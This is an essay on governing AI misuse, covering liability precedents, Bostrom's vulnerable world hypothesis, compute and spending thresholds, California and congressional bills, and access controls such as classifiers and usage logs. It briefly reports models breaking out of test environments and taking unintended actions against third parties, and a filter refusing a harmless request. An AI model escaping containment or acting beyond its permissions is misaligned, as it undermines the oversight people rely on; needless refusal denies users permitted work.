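American courts have faced a similar question about copying machines. In the 1970s Sony sold the Betamax, a video recorder that let people tape television programmes at home. Universal City Studios and Disney sued Sony, arguing that its customers were infringing copyright and that Sony was helping them. In *Sony v. Universal* (1984) the Supreme Court ruled for Sony by five votes to four. It held that a company is not liable merely for selling copying equipment if it is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". The Betamax qualified because most people used it to record a programme and watch it later, which the Court considered lawful.

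The Court did not require Sony to prove that lawful copying outweighed unlawful copying. Such a requirement could have let a copyright owner take a useful machine away from everyone because some people abused it. The studios benefited from losing, since within a decade they earned more from videocassettes than from cinemas.

*MGM v. Grokster* (2005) limited this protection. Grokster and another company, StreamCast, gave away software that let people copy files directly from each other's computers. People could use it to share files lawfully, but they mostly shared copyrighted music and films. The companies had tried to attract former users of Napster, a service that courts had shut down for infringement, and their advertising revenue grew as more people used the software. The Supreme Court held unanimously that a company is liable for its users' infringement if it distributes a product with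 the aim of promoting that infringement. It added that a failure to install filters would not by itself prove such an aim.

If courts applied both decisions to AI, the developer of a general-purpose model would not be liable, because the model has many lawful uses, but a company that advertised an app for undressing classmates in photographs could be. This distinction appeals to people who want to leave development free, since it penalises bad intentions rather than the capability.

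However, both cases concern copyright, and a judge would not have to follow them in a lawsuit over a cyberattack. The harm in the Betamax case was lost income, which a court can estimate and a company can repay. A company that runs a model on its own computers also has more control than Sony had, because it receives every request and can close an account. The Court noted that Sony's only contact with its customers came at the moment of sale. After that, Sony could neither see what they recorded nor stop them. The publisher of an open-weight model is in much the same position.

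The Argument's *We need to be able to sue AI companies* points out that nearly everyone uses AI through a website or app run by the company that created and controls the model. The article accepts that it may be unfair to blame the developer when a user has retrained a model at home to misuse it. But a developer cannot use this defence when its own service carried out the harmful request. The Betamax precedent therefore best fits open-weight models, whose misuse is hardest to stop after release.

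### Punishment afterwards and permission beforehand

Dean Ball, a policy researcher who broadly favours light regulation, distinguishes two ways of regulating use in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025): enforcing the law after someone has done harm, and imposing procedures on users beforehand in case they do. He considers punishing plainly malicious uses, such as fraud, to be the basis of sound policy for any technology. But he notes that many laws that supposedly regulate use are of the second kind. His examples include a Colorado law signed in 2024 and the AI Act's requirement that certain deployers assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they use it. Such rules can spread paperwork through the whole economy.

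Supporters of regulating use mean different things by it. Perault mostly wants governments to enforce existing laws. Howard wants rules for the fields where AI could do the most damage, such as medicine and the justice system, and those rules could easily involve prior approval.

Requiring prior approval may be a sensible way to prevent accidents, but it does little to prevent misuse. A hospital will complete an impact assessment before buying a diagnostic system, but an extortionist planning to attack the hospital will ignore the requirement. A licensing rule can help the police if it lets them arrest someone just for using a tool without a licence, as they can with an unlicensed driver. But they would first have to notice the unlicensed use, and a person running a downloaded model at home is much harder to spot than a car on the road. If nobody controls access to the model, a rule on its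 use can affect criminals mainly through the threat of punishment.

Ball doubts that the threat of punishment is enough by itself. He imagines AI agents that commit 10,000 successful frauds in a day. The police would have to respond to each one, while the model's developer might face no consequences and would have little reason to prevent the next 10,000. Ball considers it unjust to put this whole burden on taxpayers. He still expects punishment to be the main response to crimes committed with AI, but he wants frontier developers to share responsibility for preventing major harm.

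### When the threat of punishment is enough

Economists have studied when a society can rely on penalties after harm occurs. Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983) compares lawsuits over accidents with safety rules that apply in advance. In his analysis, the better choice depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the person responsible can pay for the harm, whether they might escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run. He was writing about accidents, but the same questions are useful for deliberate harm.

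Two considerations favour punishment. First, users know their own intentions, while a regulator who examines a model before release does not. Second, penalties cost little to administer when harm is rare, because courts have to act only after something has gone wrong. If one user in 100,000 is a criminal, it makes little sense to investigate the other 99,999. The 10,000 frauds a day that Ball describes would weaken the second advantage, because the courts would always be busy.

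The other two questions cause more trouble. Suppose an extortionist can gain $10,000 by attacking a hospital, which will lose $200,000 as a result. The extortionist owns $50,000, and the police catch one such attacker in ten. A court cannot collect more than the extortionist has, so the expected penalty is:

0.10 × $50,000 = $5,000

The expected penalty is only half the $10,000 gain, so an extortionist who thinks only about money will go ahead. Confiscating the $10,000 as well would reduce the expected gain only to $9,000. The attack would not be worthwhile if the extortionist could pay for all the damage, which would raise the expected penalty to $20,000, or if the police caught every attacker, which would make the penalty a certain $50,000. The threat of punishment fails because the extortionist is both fairly poor and fairly hard to catch.

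Supporters of punishment can reasonably reply that the example supports improving enforcement before limiting developers. With the same assets and gain, the threat of punishment starts to deter once the chance of capture exceeds 20 percent. At 25 percent, the expected penalty is $12,500. Perault's proposals to train prosecutors and share information are meant to improve enforcement in this way, and they would also help against criminals who don't use AI. A new limit on developers, by contrast, would affect every customer and might do nothing about an extortionist who already has a suitable model.

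Criminal penalties can also include prison. If the extortionist would pay $60,000 to avoid a prison sentence, adding that sentence raises the expected penalty to $11,000, even if the police still catch only one attacker in ten. But criminologists generally find that the likelihood of capture deters people more than the length of the sentence, so hiring investigators is probably a better investment than building prisons.

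AI may make the improvement harder to achieve. Suppose an agent lets the extortionist attack 100 hospitals and gain $1 million. An extortionist who lives in a country that refuses to hand over suspects can escape punishment for all 100 attacks, and more investigators in the victims' country may not help. Attacking on this scale would be foolish if each attack carried a separate 10 percent chance of capture, since the chance of escaping every time would be about 3 in 100,000 (0.9^100), but the refusal to hand over suspects protects the extortionist in every case. Penalties also do not deter someone who expects to die in the attack.

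Another remedy is to make a second party pay. Legislators often do this when that party has more money than the wrongdoer and some control over the wrongdoer's actions, as when an employer pays for damage that an employee causes. A company that runs an AI model fits this description fairly well. It is easy to find, can monitor its customers' requests, and usually has far more than $50,000, though it still could not pay for the damage from an epidemic. The publisher of an open-weight model may be just as rich, but can do very little about misuse after publication.

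One commenter quoted in *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)* rejects this remedy on principle, calling it "an absurd overreach which ignores people's agency". The essay replies that this is the wrong way to think about product liability in general. The economic case for liability requires only that the company be better placed than the criminal to prevent the harm, even if the criminal is more guilty.

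A victim would currently find it hard to recover money from an American software company. Hyperdimensional, Ball's newsletter, explains that software developers disclaim liability in their customer contracts. Those contracts don't bind a hospital that was never a customer, but its lawyers would still have difficulty because nobody has clearly defined what reasonable care means in software development. If the law stays as it is, the criminal will often be the only person who can be made to pay.

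This kind of liability comes after the harm, like punishment, but it falls on the company and gives it a reason to change how it builds and runs its models. Howard and Ng objected to such liability in SB 1047. Perault's essay focuses on compliance rules and on holding perpetrators accountable, so a person could accept much of his argument and still want companies to pay for misuse that they could cheaply have prevented.

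In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), Shavell concludes that using both liability and regulation is generally better than using one alone. He assumes that regulators don't know enough about the risks and that some wrongdoers will escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay, so either method can be better than the other. For small frauds by people within reach of the police, the regulator's ignorance is the greater problem, and governments can rely mainly on punishment. For an attack that could kill thousands of people, no individual could pay for the harm, and the case for acting before it occurs is much stronger.

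## The case for restricting what is built and who may build it

Some attacks would do so much damage that punishing the attackers afterwards would not be an adequate remedy, so a government has to prevent them. Many people who worry about misuse would start by restricting the companies that build AI.

One reason to restrict development is that frontier AI companies are easy to find. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, put the number of American firms at the frontier at five to ten, each spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to produce its systems. A small team of inspectors could visit all of these firms, but not all of their customers.

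The other reason is that software is easy to copy, and training is the last stage at which one decision is certain to cover every copy. Suppose a company discovers during training that its new model can guide an amateur through making a virus. The company can remove that ability or cancel the release, and its decision will apply to every future copy. Once it has published the weights, it can no longer do either. A company that keeps its weights private can still alter or withdraw the model for all its customers after release, but it has no control over a stolen copy.

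### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the best-known argument that some technologies are too dangerous to deal with after they are invented. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back, because nobody can un-invent a technology. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and others have been various shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom attributes the fact that humanity has not yet drawn one to luck.

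Bostrom's main thought experiment is called "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

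Szilard would have wanted to keep the discovery secret. But to persuade other physicists not to publish similar work, he would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the secret further. If the American government had closed every physics department, the expelled students would have wondered why, and some would have guessed correctly. Scientists in other countries would have made the discovery on their own. Governments could then have tried to confiscate the ingredients, but glass would still have been everywhere. Bostrom expects extortionists, nihilists and people who were merely curious would have destroyed many cities.

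Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means harm at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

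The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly how the world works now. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns. No institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital security is at stake. People also have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it.

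Punishment would fail because of the apocalyptic residual, the people who would go ahead with an attack even if they were certain to be caught. An extortionist who wants money, by contrast, will give up if capture becomes likely enough. Bostrom finds it plausible that the residual makes up more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion. That figure is a guess, but even a share a hundred times smaller would leave 80 people, who could destroy many cities if nuclear weapons were easy to make.

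A technology can be a black ball even if it is harder to use than glass and a battery. Bostrom imagines a team of five moderately skilled people who need a year to build one small nuclear bomb. Civilisation could probably survive that technology, because most cities would escape. If the same team could spend the year making a germ that kills billions, a single success would be enough to devastate civilisation. This is why people who favour development rules for AI talk so much about biology. It might be enough for an AI model to bring such an attack within reach of a few more small groups, even if most people still couldn't carry one out.

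Easy nukes is one of four kinds of vulnerability in the paper. In another, powerful states have strong reasons to use a destructive technology before their rivals do. In a third, millions of people each do a little harm that adds up to a catastrophe, as would happen if global warming were much worse. The last is an accident caused by a risk that nobody noticed.

Bostrom considers four possible responses:

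1. Restrict technological development.
2. Change people's motives, so that nobody wants to cause such destruction.
3. Establish extremely effective preventive policing.
4. Establish effective global governance.

He thinks the first two have only limited promise. Stopping all technological development is hardly realistic, and permanent stagnation would itself be a catastrophe. Changing people's motives helps little when one person whose motives haven't changed may be enough to cause disaster. He suggests that halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce the risk from technologies like easy nukes by only 5 or 10 percent.

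That leaves policing and global governance. Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show how far policing might have to go. Everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and software monitors the recordings and alerts an officer to anything suspicious. Bostrom acknowledges that such a system could protect despots from rebellion, and he does not say whether the benefits would outweigh the dangers. He points out that the system would take years to build, while there might be only days of warning before a black ball.

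Nick Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", which is often cited in support of restricting technology, is mostly about surveillance and world government, but it also supports narrow restrictions. Bostrom recommends slowing the most dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, so that the protection arrives first if possible, which he calls differential technological development. For example, he would discourage research into using lasers to enrich uranium, because it could make bombs easier to build and would lower the price of nuclear energy only slightly. He also suggests that a few closely monitored companies could sell DNA synthesis as a service, instead of letting anybody buy a synthesis machine. AI companies already do something similar when they keep a model's weights private and sell access to it.

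The hypothesis also indirectly supports development rules. If a dangerous capability spreads to everyone, a government may feel that it has to watch everyone. Inspecting ten companies would be much less intrusive. This comparison should appeal to people who oppose development rules because they value freedom, if they accept that the danger is real.

The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, was sceptical that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and he warned about the drawbacks of relying too heavily on governance. The hypothesis also does not establish whether AI is a black ball. It shows that punishment would be inadequate if AI made mass killing easy enough, and that restricting AI would work only if its ingredients were harder to get than glass.

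### Chips as the new uranium

AI does have a scarce ingredient, the specialised chips needed in very large numbers to train a new frontier model, although anyone can copy a model once it is trained. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, compare these chips to uranium. They want states to keep dangerous AI away from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states, much as states have kept nuclear weapons from spreading. The nuclear precedent is encouraging because, when Bostrom wrote, nine states had nuclear weapons and nobody believed that a terrorist group had ever had one.

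Their plan for nonproliferation has three parts. The first is compute security, which means knowing where the most advanced chips are and preventing smugglers from moving them. Governments would monitor shipments, track inventories and verify that owners had scrapped their obsolete chips. Manufacturers could also update the chips' built-in software so that each chip can report its location.

The second part is information security. A thief who copies a model's weights gets the result of a billion-dollar project without needing the chips that trained it. AI companies would therefore have to fix weaknesses in their networks and guard against employees who might leak or steal the weights.

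The third part, AI security, consists of safeguards in the model and in the service that provides it. AI companies would check who their customers are, watch for malicious use and train their models to refuse harmful requests, just as companies that synthesise DNA can screen their orders and refuse to make known pathogens.

Each part blocks a different route to misuse. A terrorist group without chips cannot train a frontier model, and if it cannot steal one either, it has to use a company's service, where the safeguards apply. But if a company publishes the weights of an equally capable model, the group can download it and remove the safeguards. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore list open-weight AI among the things that increase the danger.

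The plan proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues mainly restricts who may build and obtain powerful AI, but it would not stop American companies from building it. They consider voluntary pauses futile and want the United States to make more of its own chips. They rely on deterrence to restrain rival powers, since a state that sought AI dominance could expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

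The comparison with uranium is weaker in two respects. A country needs more uranium for every bomb it builds, while one training run produces a model that anyone with the weights can copy without limit. Physics also limits how little uranium a bomb can use, while researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer chips. Chip controls can therefore delay the spread of a given capability but are unlikely to prevent it permanently. For this reason, the policy researcher Helen Toner would use the delay to prepare society's defences. A delay is still useful if the first people to obtain a capability know how to defend against it.

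### SB 1047 and rules for models

A government that puts duties on AI developers has to decide which developers to cover. It can base the rule on the model, on the company, or on both. California has tried rules based on the model alone and rules based on both.

SB 1047 applied to AI models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, roughly the top speed of a leading AI chip at the time, would need more than 3,000 years to do that many. Ten thousand such chips running at full speed would need about four months.

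No research showed that models become dangerous at exactly this threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan explain that most supporters of the bill treated the number as a rough way to capture the generation of models after GPT-4, Gemini 1.5, Llama 3 and Claude 3. Critics replied that computation gets cheaper every year, so the rule would eventually apply to models far behind the frontier. The legislature responded by adding the $100 million minimum for training costs.

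A developer of such a model would mainly have had to submit a safety plan explaining how it would test for "critical harms" and reduce their risk, and to take reasonable care to prevent them. Critical harms were certain kinds of disaster that caused mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. If a developer failed to take reasonable care and such a disaster followed, the state's attorney general could have sued for damages.

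These duties would have applied to misuse as well as accidents. If a terrorist had used a model to attack the power grid, a court would have asked whether the developer had taken reasonable precautions against that kind of use.

When Newsom vetoed the bill, he wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill took no account of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

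The first objection soon looked stronger than many people had expected. In September 2024, the month of the veto, OpenAI released early versions of o1, a model it had trained to reason at length before answering. Earlier models had improved largely because companies used more computation to train them, but o1 also improved when it had more computation to spend on answering a question. It did much better than other frontier models at mathematics and at coding, which matters for cyberattacks. OpenAI also released o1-mini, a far smaller version that beat many frontier models in both subjects. Ball and Ramakrishnan think SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini.

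A threshold based on training compute is a serious problem for a rule about misuse in particular, because it would exempt many of the small models that criminals could most easily use. A small model needs less computing power to run, so if its weights are public, a criminal is more likely to be able to use it at home.

Training is also becoming harder to define. When legislators first proposed these thresholds, companies typically used about 99 percent of a model's training compute on the first stage, in which the model learns to predict text. By the time Ball and Ramakrishnan wrote, observers put the share for later stages at 10 to 20 percent, and many expected it to rise. Companies also use existing models to generate practice material for new ones. If a company uses 9 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 2 × 10^25 to generate the practice material, the total is 1.1 × 10^26,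 and the law applies only if generating the material counts as training.

Ball and Ramakrishnan list several more questions of this kind. A law could count failed training runs or ignore them. If a model keeps learning after its release, all the computation its users pay for might count as training. And if an AI system covered by the law invents a better design, a company might use it to build an equally dangerous model that falls below the threshold. Legislators can answer these questions, but states may answer them differently, and companies have a reason to stay just under the threshold.

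Defenders of compute thresholds can fairly reply that laws often use imperfect stand-ins. Age is a poor measure of maturity, but a bartender can check it without assessing every customer's character. Compute is similarly convenient because a company has to plan for it before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model's abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that using a stand-in is not objectionable in itself, and they concede that nobody has found a better one among the properties of models.

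Compute thresholds become outdated, and the usual remedy is to let an agency change them. SB 1047 would have allowed a state agency to do so from 2027. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold if it is capable enough. Updating the threshold deals with cheaper computation quite well, but it works less well for models like o1-mini, because a threshold low enough to include them would also include many harmless models. Designating individual models is more useful in such cases, but the agency needs experts who can recognise a dangerous model, and governments have few of them.

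### Rules for companies

Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a legal scholar, would deal with these problems by regulating companies. In a paper written before Ball joined the White House's science office, they propose that the law apply to any company that spends more than a certain amount on AI research and development, such as $1 billion a year. American law often takes this approach in banking and insurance, where companies invent new products faster than regulators can write rules for each one.

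A company covered by this spending test could not escape the law by making its models smaller, so the law would treat o1 and o1-mini the same. Regulators would need to determine how much the company spends instead of which computation counts as training. This is easier because companies already keep accounts.

The approach also covers dangers that do not belong to any one model. An employee might sabotage a company's internal safety systems, or a spy might steal its training methods. A rule that applies only once a company releases a model would miss both. Dangerous abilities may also appear during training, when they are hardest to measure. Regulators who already have a relationship with the company are more likely to learn about such abilities early. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this kind of learning perhaps the most important purpose of regulation for now, since experts still disagree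 about how large the risks are.

They do not say how strict the rules should be. A spending test could trigger anything from a duty to publish a safety policy to full licensing.

The spending test also has weaknesses. A start-up that spends $200 million a year would be exempt even if it found a cheap way to build a very dangerous model. A car manufacturer that spends $2 billion on self-driving software might come under rules designed for chatbots and AI agents, unless the law defined AI research more narrowly. A large developer might split its spending among subsidiaries, so the law would have to count their combined spending. The $1 billion threshold could also become outdated, since AI systems that do research themselves may make research cheaper.

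For misuse, the first of these gaps is the most worrying. The companies most likely to publish a capable model without much thought about criminals may not be the ones that spend the most. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave some room for rules about models and uses alongside company-based rules. But keeping one particular ability away from terrorists requires watching more than just the biggest spenders.

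### SB 53 and the combined test

California's second attempt set thresholds for both models and companies. In September 2025, a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It applies to any developer that trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Its heavier duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates together also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

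A start-up that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and earns $50 million therefore has only the lighter duties, and a supermarket chain that earns $50 billion but trains no frontier models has none. The total under SB 53 includes the computation that a developer uses for fine-tuning and other later training, but not the computation that a model uses to answer questions, so a small model that reasons for a long time can still fall outside the law.

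Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A large developer must also publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, including how it protects its weights from theft. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. One of its examples is expert-level help with making a biological weapon.

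Under SB 53, a large developer writes and publishes its own framework, which it can change if it publishes the reasons. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of the law, including when a large developer breaks its own published rules. But the law does not require a company to get approval for anything, and the state cannot use it to block a release.

This is much less than SB 1047 would have required, and it has been easier to pass. New York and Illinois have since enacted their own laws, which also cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that how California carries out its law will matter for AI governance elsewhere in the country and abroad.

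Effective restrictions depend partly on clear definitions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which comments on a separate proposal, warns about the phrase "critical safety incident". In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring companies to report serious cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, but four years later there was still no settled definition of which incidents they had to report. If companies cannot tell which incidents count, they may report too few, or so many that nobody reads the reports.

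### Three bills in Congress

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have required frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks and reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Government-licensed private auditors, called independent verification organisations, would have inspected them. The Institute for Law & AI compares the draft's reporting duties to those in California and New York, and notes that the draft authorised $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body.

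In return, the draft would have given companies some relief from state regulation by banning, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The two representatives followed the draft in July with the FRONTIER Act. Its stated purpose, according to the House of Representatives' text of *The FRONTIER Act*, was federal oversight of both the development and the deployment of frontier AI.

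The three main proposals in Congress by December were Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. None would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. All three would let the government block dangerous models, but they differ in how much a company must do before the government steps in.

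The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. It would set up evaluations by independent organisations but contains no binding federal safety standards. In this respect it resembles disclosure rules, which mainly give the government information and leave companies to decide how safe a model should be. However, its power to block a model goes well beyond SB 53.

Many campaigners think disclosure is too weak. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen wrote to the leaders of the Senate. They argued that transparency will keep falling short unless Congress also creates binding standards. They wanted the government to set those standards itself and independent audits to be compulsory. Disclosure alone would not prevent misuse if, for example, a company reported that its model could help an amateur make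 a virus and then released the model anyway. The public would know about the danger but would be no safer.

The MONITOR Act, which Schiff announced on December 3 in a release carried by Targeted News Service, would require prior approval and have independent organisations evaluate the models. An earlier bipartisan proposal, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in September 2025, would have created a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers could not have put an advanced system on the market until it met the programme's safety criteria, as Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported. The programme was also meant to give Congress empirical data for later rules, according to the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*.

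When a regulator is slow, a power to block lets a company release its model, while a duty to seek approval keeps the model in the laboratory. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposal with a weak version of the first rule. Evaluators could not block a model at all, and a company could go ahead if they missed a deadline. The institute concluded that the rule would bind companies only as far as the agency had enough staff and tools to keep up. Under an approval rule, the same shortage of staff would keep useful models from the public, including security firms that protect hospitals.

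The SAFE AI Act, which Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined on November 19, goes furthest. It is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, Maloy. In a statement from her office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments.

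Under the draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. A model used only internally can still be stolen and misused. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. This liability seems aimed at incidents like the break-ins of summer 2026. It is less clear that it would help a hospital whose attacker had told the model exactly what to do.

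The draft would also let CAISI limit the pace of development, which no earlier bill had directly attempted. CAISI could require companies to accept "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what they put into development, and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that it could in effect ban fully automated AI research. These powers are mainly meant to keep people in control of AI, but a slower pace would also help against misuse by giving hospitals and software companies more time to fix security weaknesses before attackers got better tools.

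Compliance with a limit on pace would be difficult to measure because capabilities do not grow in units that a regulator can count. A model may improve slowly on most tasks and suddenly on one. Inputs such as compute are easier to count, but a limit on them would have the same problem as the 10^26 threshold whenever researchers found a more efficient method. The draft's timing is also a problem, because the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once but most of the other measures would not start for 18 months.

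Some legislators would go beyond limiting the pace of AI development. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Such a ban would do little about the misuse of existing models.

### Whether licensing protects big companies

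Perault and Howard's objection that development rules favour companies with large legal teams applies most strongly to licensing. The largest companies also talk to the regulator most often and may end up shaping its standards. This concern is plausible, given that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate committee in May 2023 that the government should create an agency to license the most capable models.

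Defenders reply that SB 1047's cost test, SB 53's revenue test and Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test spare small companies. None of these rules would require a student or a three-person start-up to get a licence.

This is a good answer for small companies, but a weaker one for the companies most likely to challenge the leaders, which are already large or soon will be. Suppose a challenger spends $500 million on training a model and $10 million on satisfying the regulator. Regulation adds only 2 percent to its costs, and the main obstacle to competing is still the price of chips. But if the challenger also has to wait six months for approval, its model may be out of date when it reaches customers. An established company would face the same delay but could keep selling its previous model in the meantime.

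Recent lobbying also complicates the idea that leading companies want strict rules. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) wrote that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably made it legally harder than before to stop the release of a dangerous model. Hashim thought it read as if Anthropic had put its business interests ahead of safety. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

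If strict rules reliably benefited the leading companies, a company in Anthropic's position would have had little reason to propose weak ones. But one company's draft cannot settle whether strict rules do benefit them, and a weak federal law can also serve large companies if it prevents a stronger one. Legislators who want to restrain these companies should therefore examine who would set the standards, how long approval would take and whether a new developer could get a decision as quickly as an established one.

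## The case for controlling access to the most capable systems

A rule that keeps a dangerous model off the market also keeps it from everyone who would use it well. Some people therefore favour a compromise that lets companies build the most capable systems but controls who uses them and for what. A firm that protects hospitals could then use a model to find weak points in their networks, while an extortionist could not.

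Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues along these lines, although he also wants to slow development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that whether someone can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developers' safeguards and how they test them. But a developer can maintain safeguards only while it controls the model, so this approach requires companies to keep the weights of their best models private.

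### Structured access

Toby Shevlane, an AI governance researcher, set out the approach in *Structured access* (2022). The developer keeps the model instead of publishing it, and controls how people interact with it. Some controls limit what people can do with the model, and others stop them from modifying or copying it to get around those limits. Both are easier to enforce when the model runs on the developer's computers than when each customer has a copy.

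One way to control access is to check customers' identities. Banks must do this before they open an account, and Anderljung and Hazell suggest that AI companies could compare their users with lists of known scammers, potential terrorists and organisations under American trade restrictions. AI companies can also ask for proof when someone claims to work for a security firm, as the group behind the 2025 break-ins did. But an extortionist may not be on any list before the first attack, and checking a corporate customer reveals little about each of its employees.

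A filter examines the request or the answer instead of the person. It is often a separate program, called a classifier, that estimates whether a text breaks the rules. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* describes classifiers that check answers about cybersecurity and biology while the model is writing them. If a classifier detects a possible violation in a high-risk case, the system may pause while a larger model reviews the conversation. OpenAI withholds the answer if the larger model finds that it breaks the rules. Filters work best on answers that would be dangerous to give to almost anyone. They work much less well when a security firm and an extortionist want the same answer. They can also be crude, and in 2023 OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 still rejected a request for a picture of Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat.

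Usage logs let a company look for patterns over weeks and across many conversations. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked several accounts whose activity could have supported the development of biological weapons (McPhillips, 2026, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*). Blocking an account does not erase what its owner has already learned, and the number of accounts blocked does not measure how many the company missed. Logs also help the police after an attack, because records that connect the attack to a paying customer raise the chance of catching the attacker. Access controls can therefore make punishment more effective.

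In a staged release, a company gives a model to a small group first and to larger groups later. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019, publishing the smallest version in February and the full model in November. The company can fix problems between stages, while few people have access. However, the early users are usually people it trusts, so their use shows more about how often the safeguards interrupt honest work than about what criminals will try. Once everyone has access, the company has to rely on its other controls.

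Anderljung and Hazell show how these controls could work together in a case from drug discovery. In 2021 two researchers had a program called MegaSyn search for poisons instead of medicines. It ran for a few hours on a 2015 MacBook and listed more than 40,000 toxic molecules, some predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. Anderljung and Hazell would offer such programs only through an online service that withholds molecules above a certain toxicity and records who asked for what. Scientists who work on antidotes could apply for approval to see the rest.

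The researchers built MegaSyn from public data and software, so a skilled chemist could build another. Anderljung and Hazell accept this, but think it is still worth reducing the number of people who could do harm. They also suspect that controls on chemicals and on the companies that synthesise them matter more in this case.

### When a restriction is worth its cost

Access controls come early in the Misuse Chain, the sequence from capability to harm to response, when a company knows little about what a user intends. Anderljung and Hazell would therefore generally prefer measures later in the chain. They give three conditions that strengthen the case for restricting a capability:

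1. Measures at the later stages do not work well enough. It is hard to defend against a nuclear weapon, for example, and retaliation risks a wider war, so states try to keep the weapons from spreading.
2. The harm from misuse is large. It may exceed the benefits, as with an app that removes clothes from photographs of real people, or it may be so severe that even a costly restriction is worthwhile.
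3. The restriction has little effect on legitimate use.

Although a model cannot reliably recognise phishing emails, they mostly do not justify controlling access to it, because email providers can screen incoming messages whether or not AI wrote them. Anderljung and Hazell conclude that the best measures against targeted phishing may be those that protect the recipient, although they would still have AI companies log suspicious requests.

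They also express the Misuse-Use Tradeoff as an equation:

Misuse-Use Tradeoff = Value Ratio × Targetedness Ratio

The Value Ratio is the total harm from misuse divided by the total value of legitimate use. The Targetedness Ratio compares how strongly the restriction affects each:

Targetedness Ratio = (% of misuses caught ÷ % of uses caught) × (average effect on a misuse ÷ average effect on a use)

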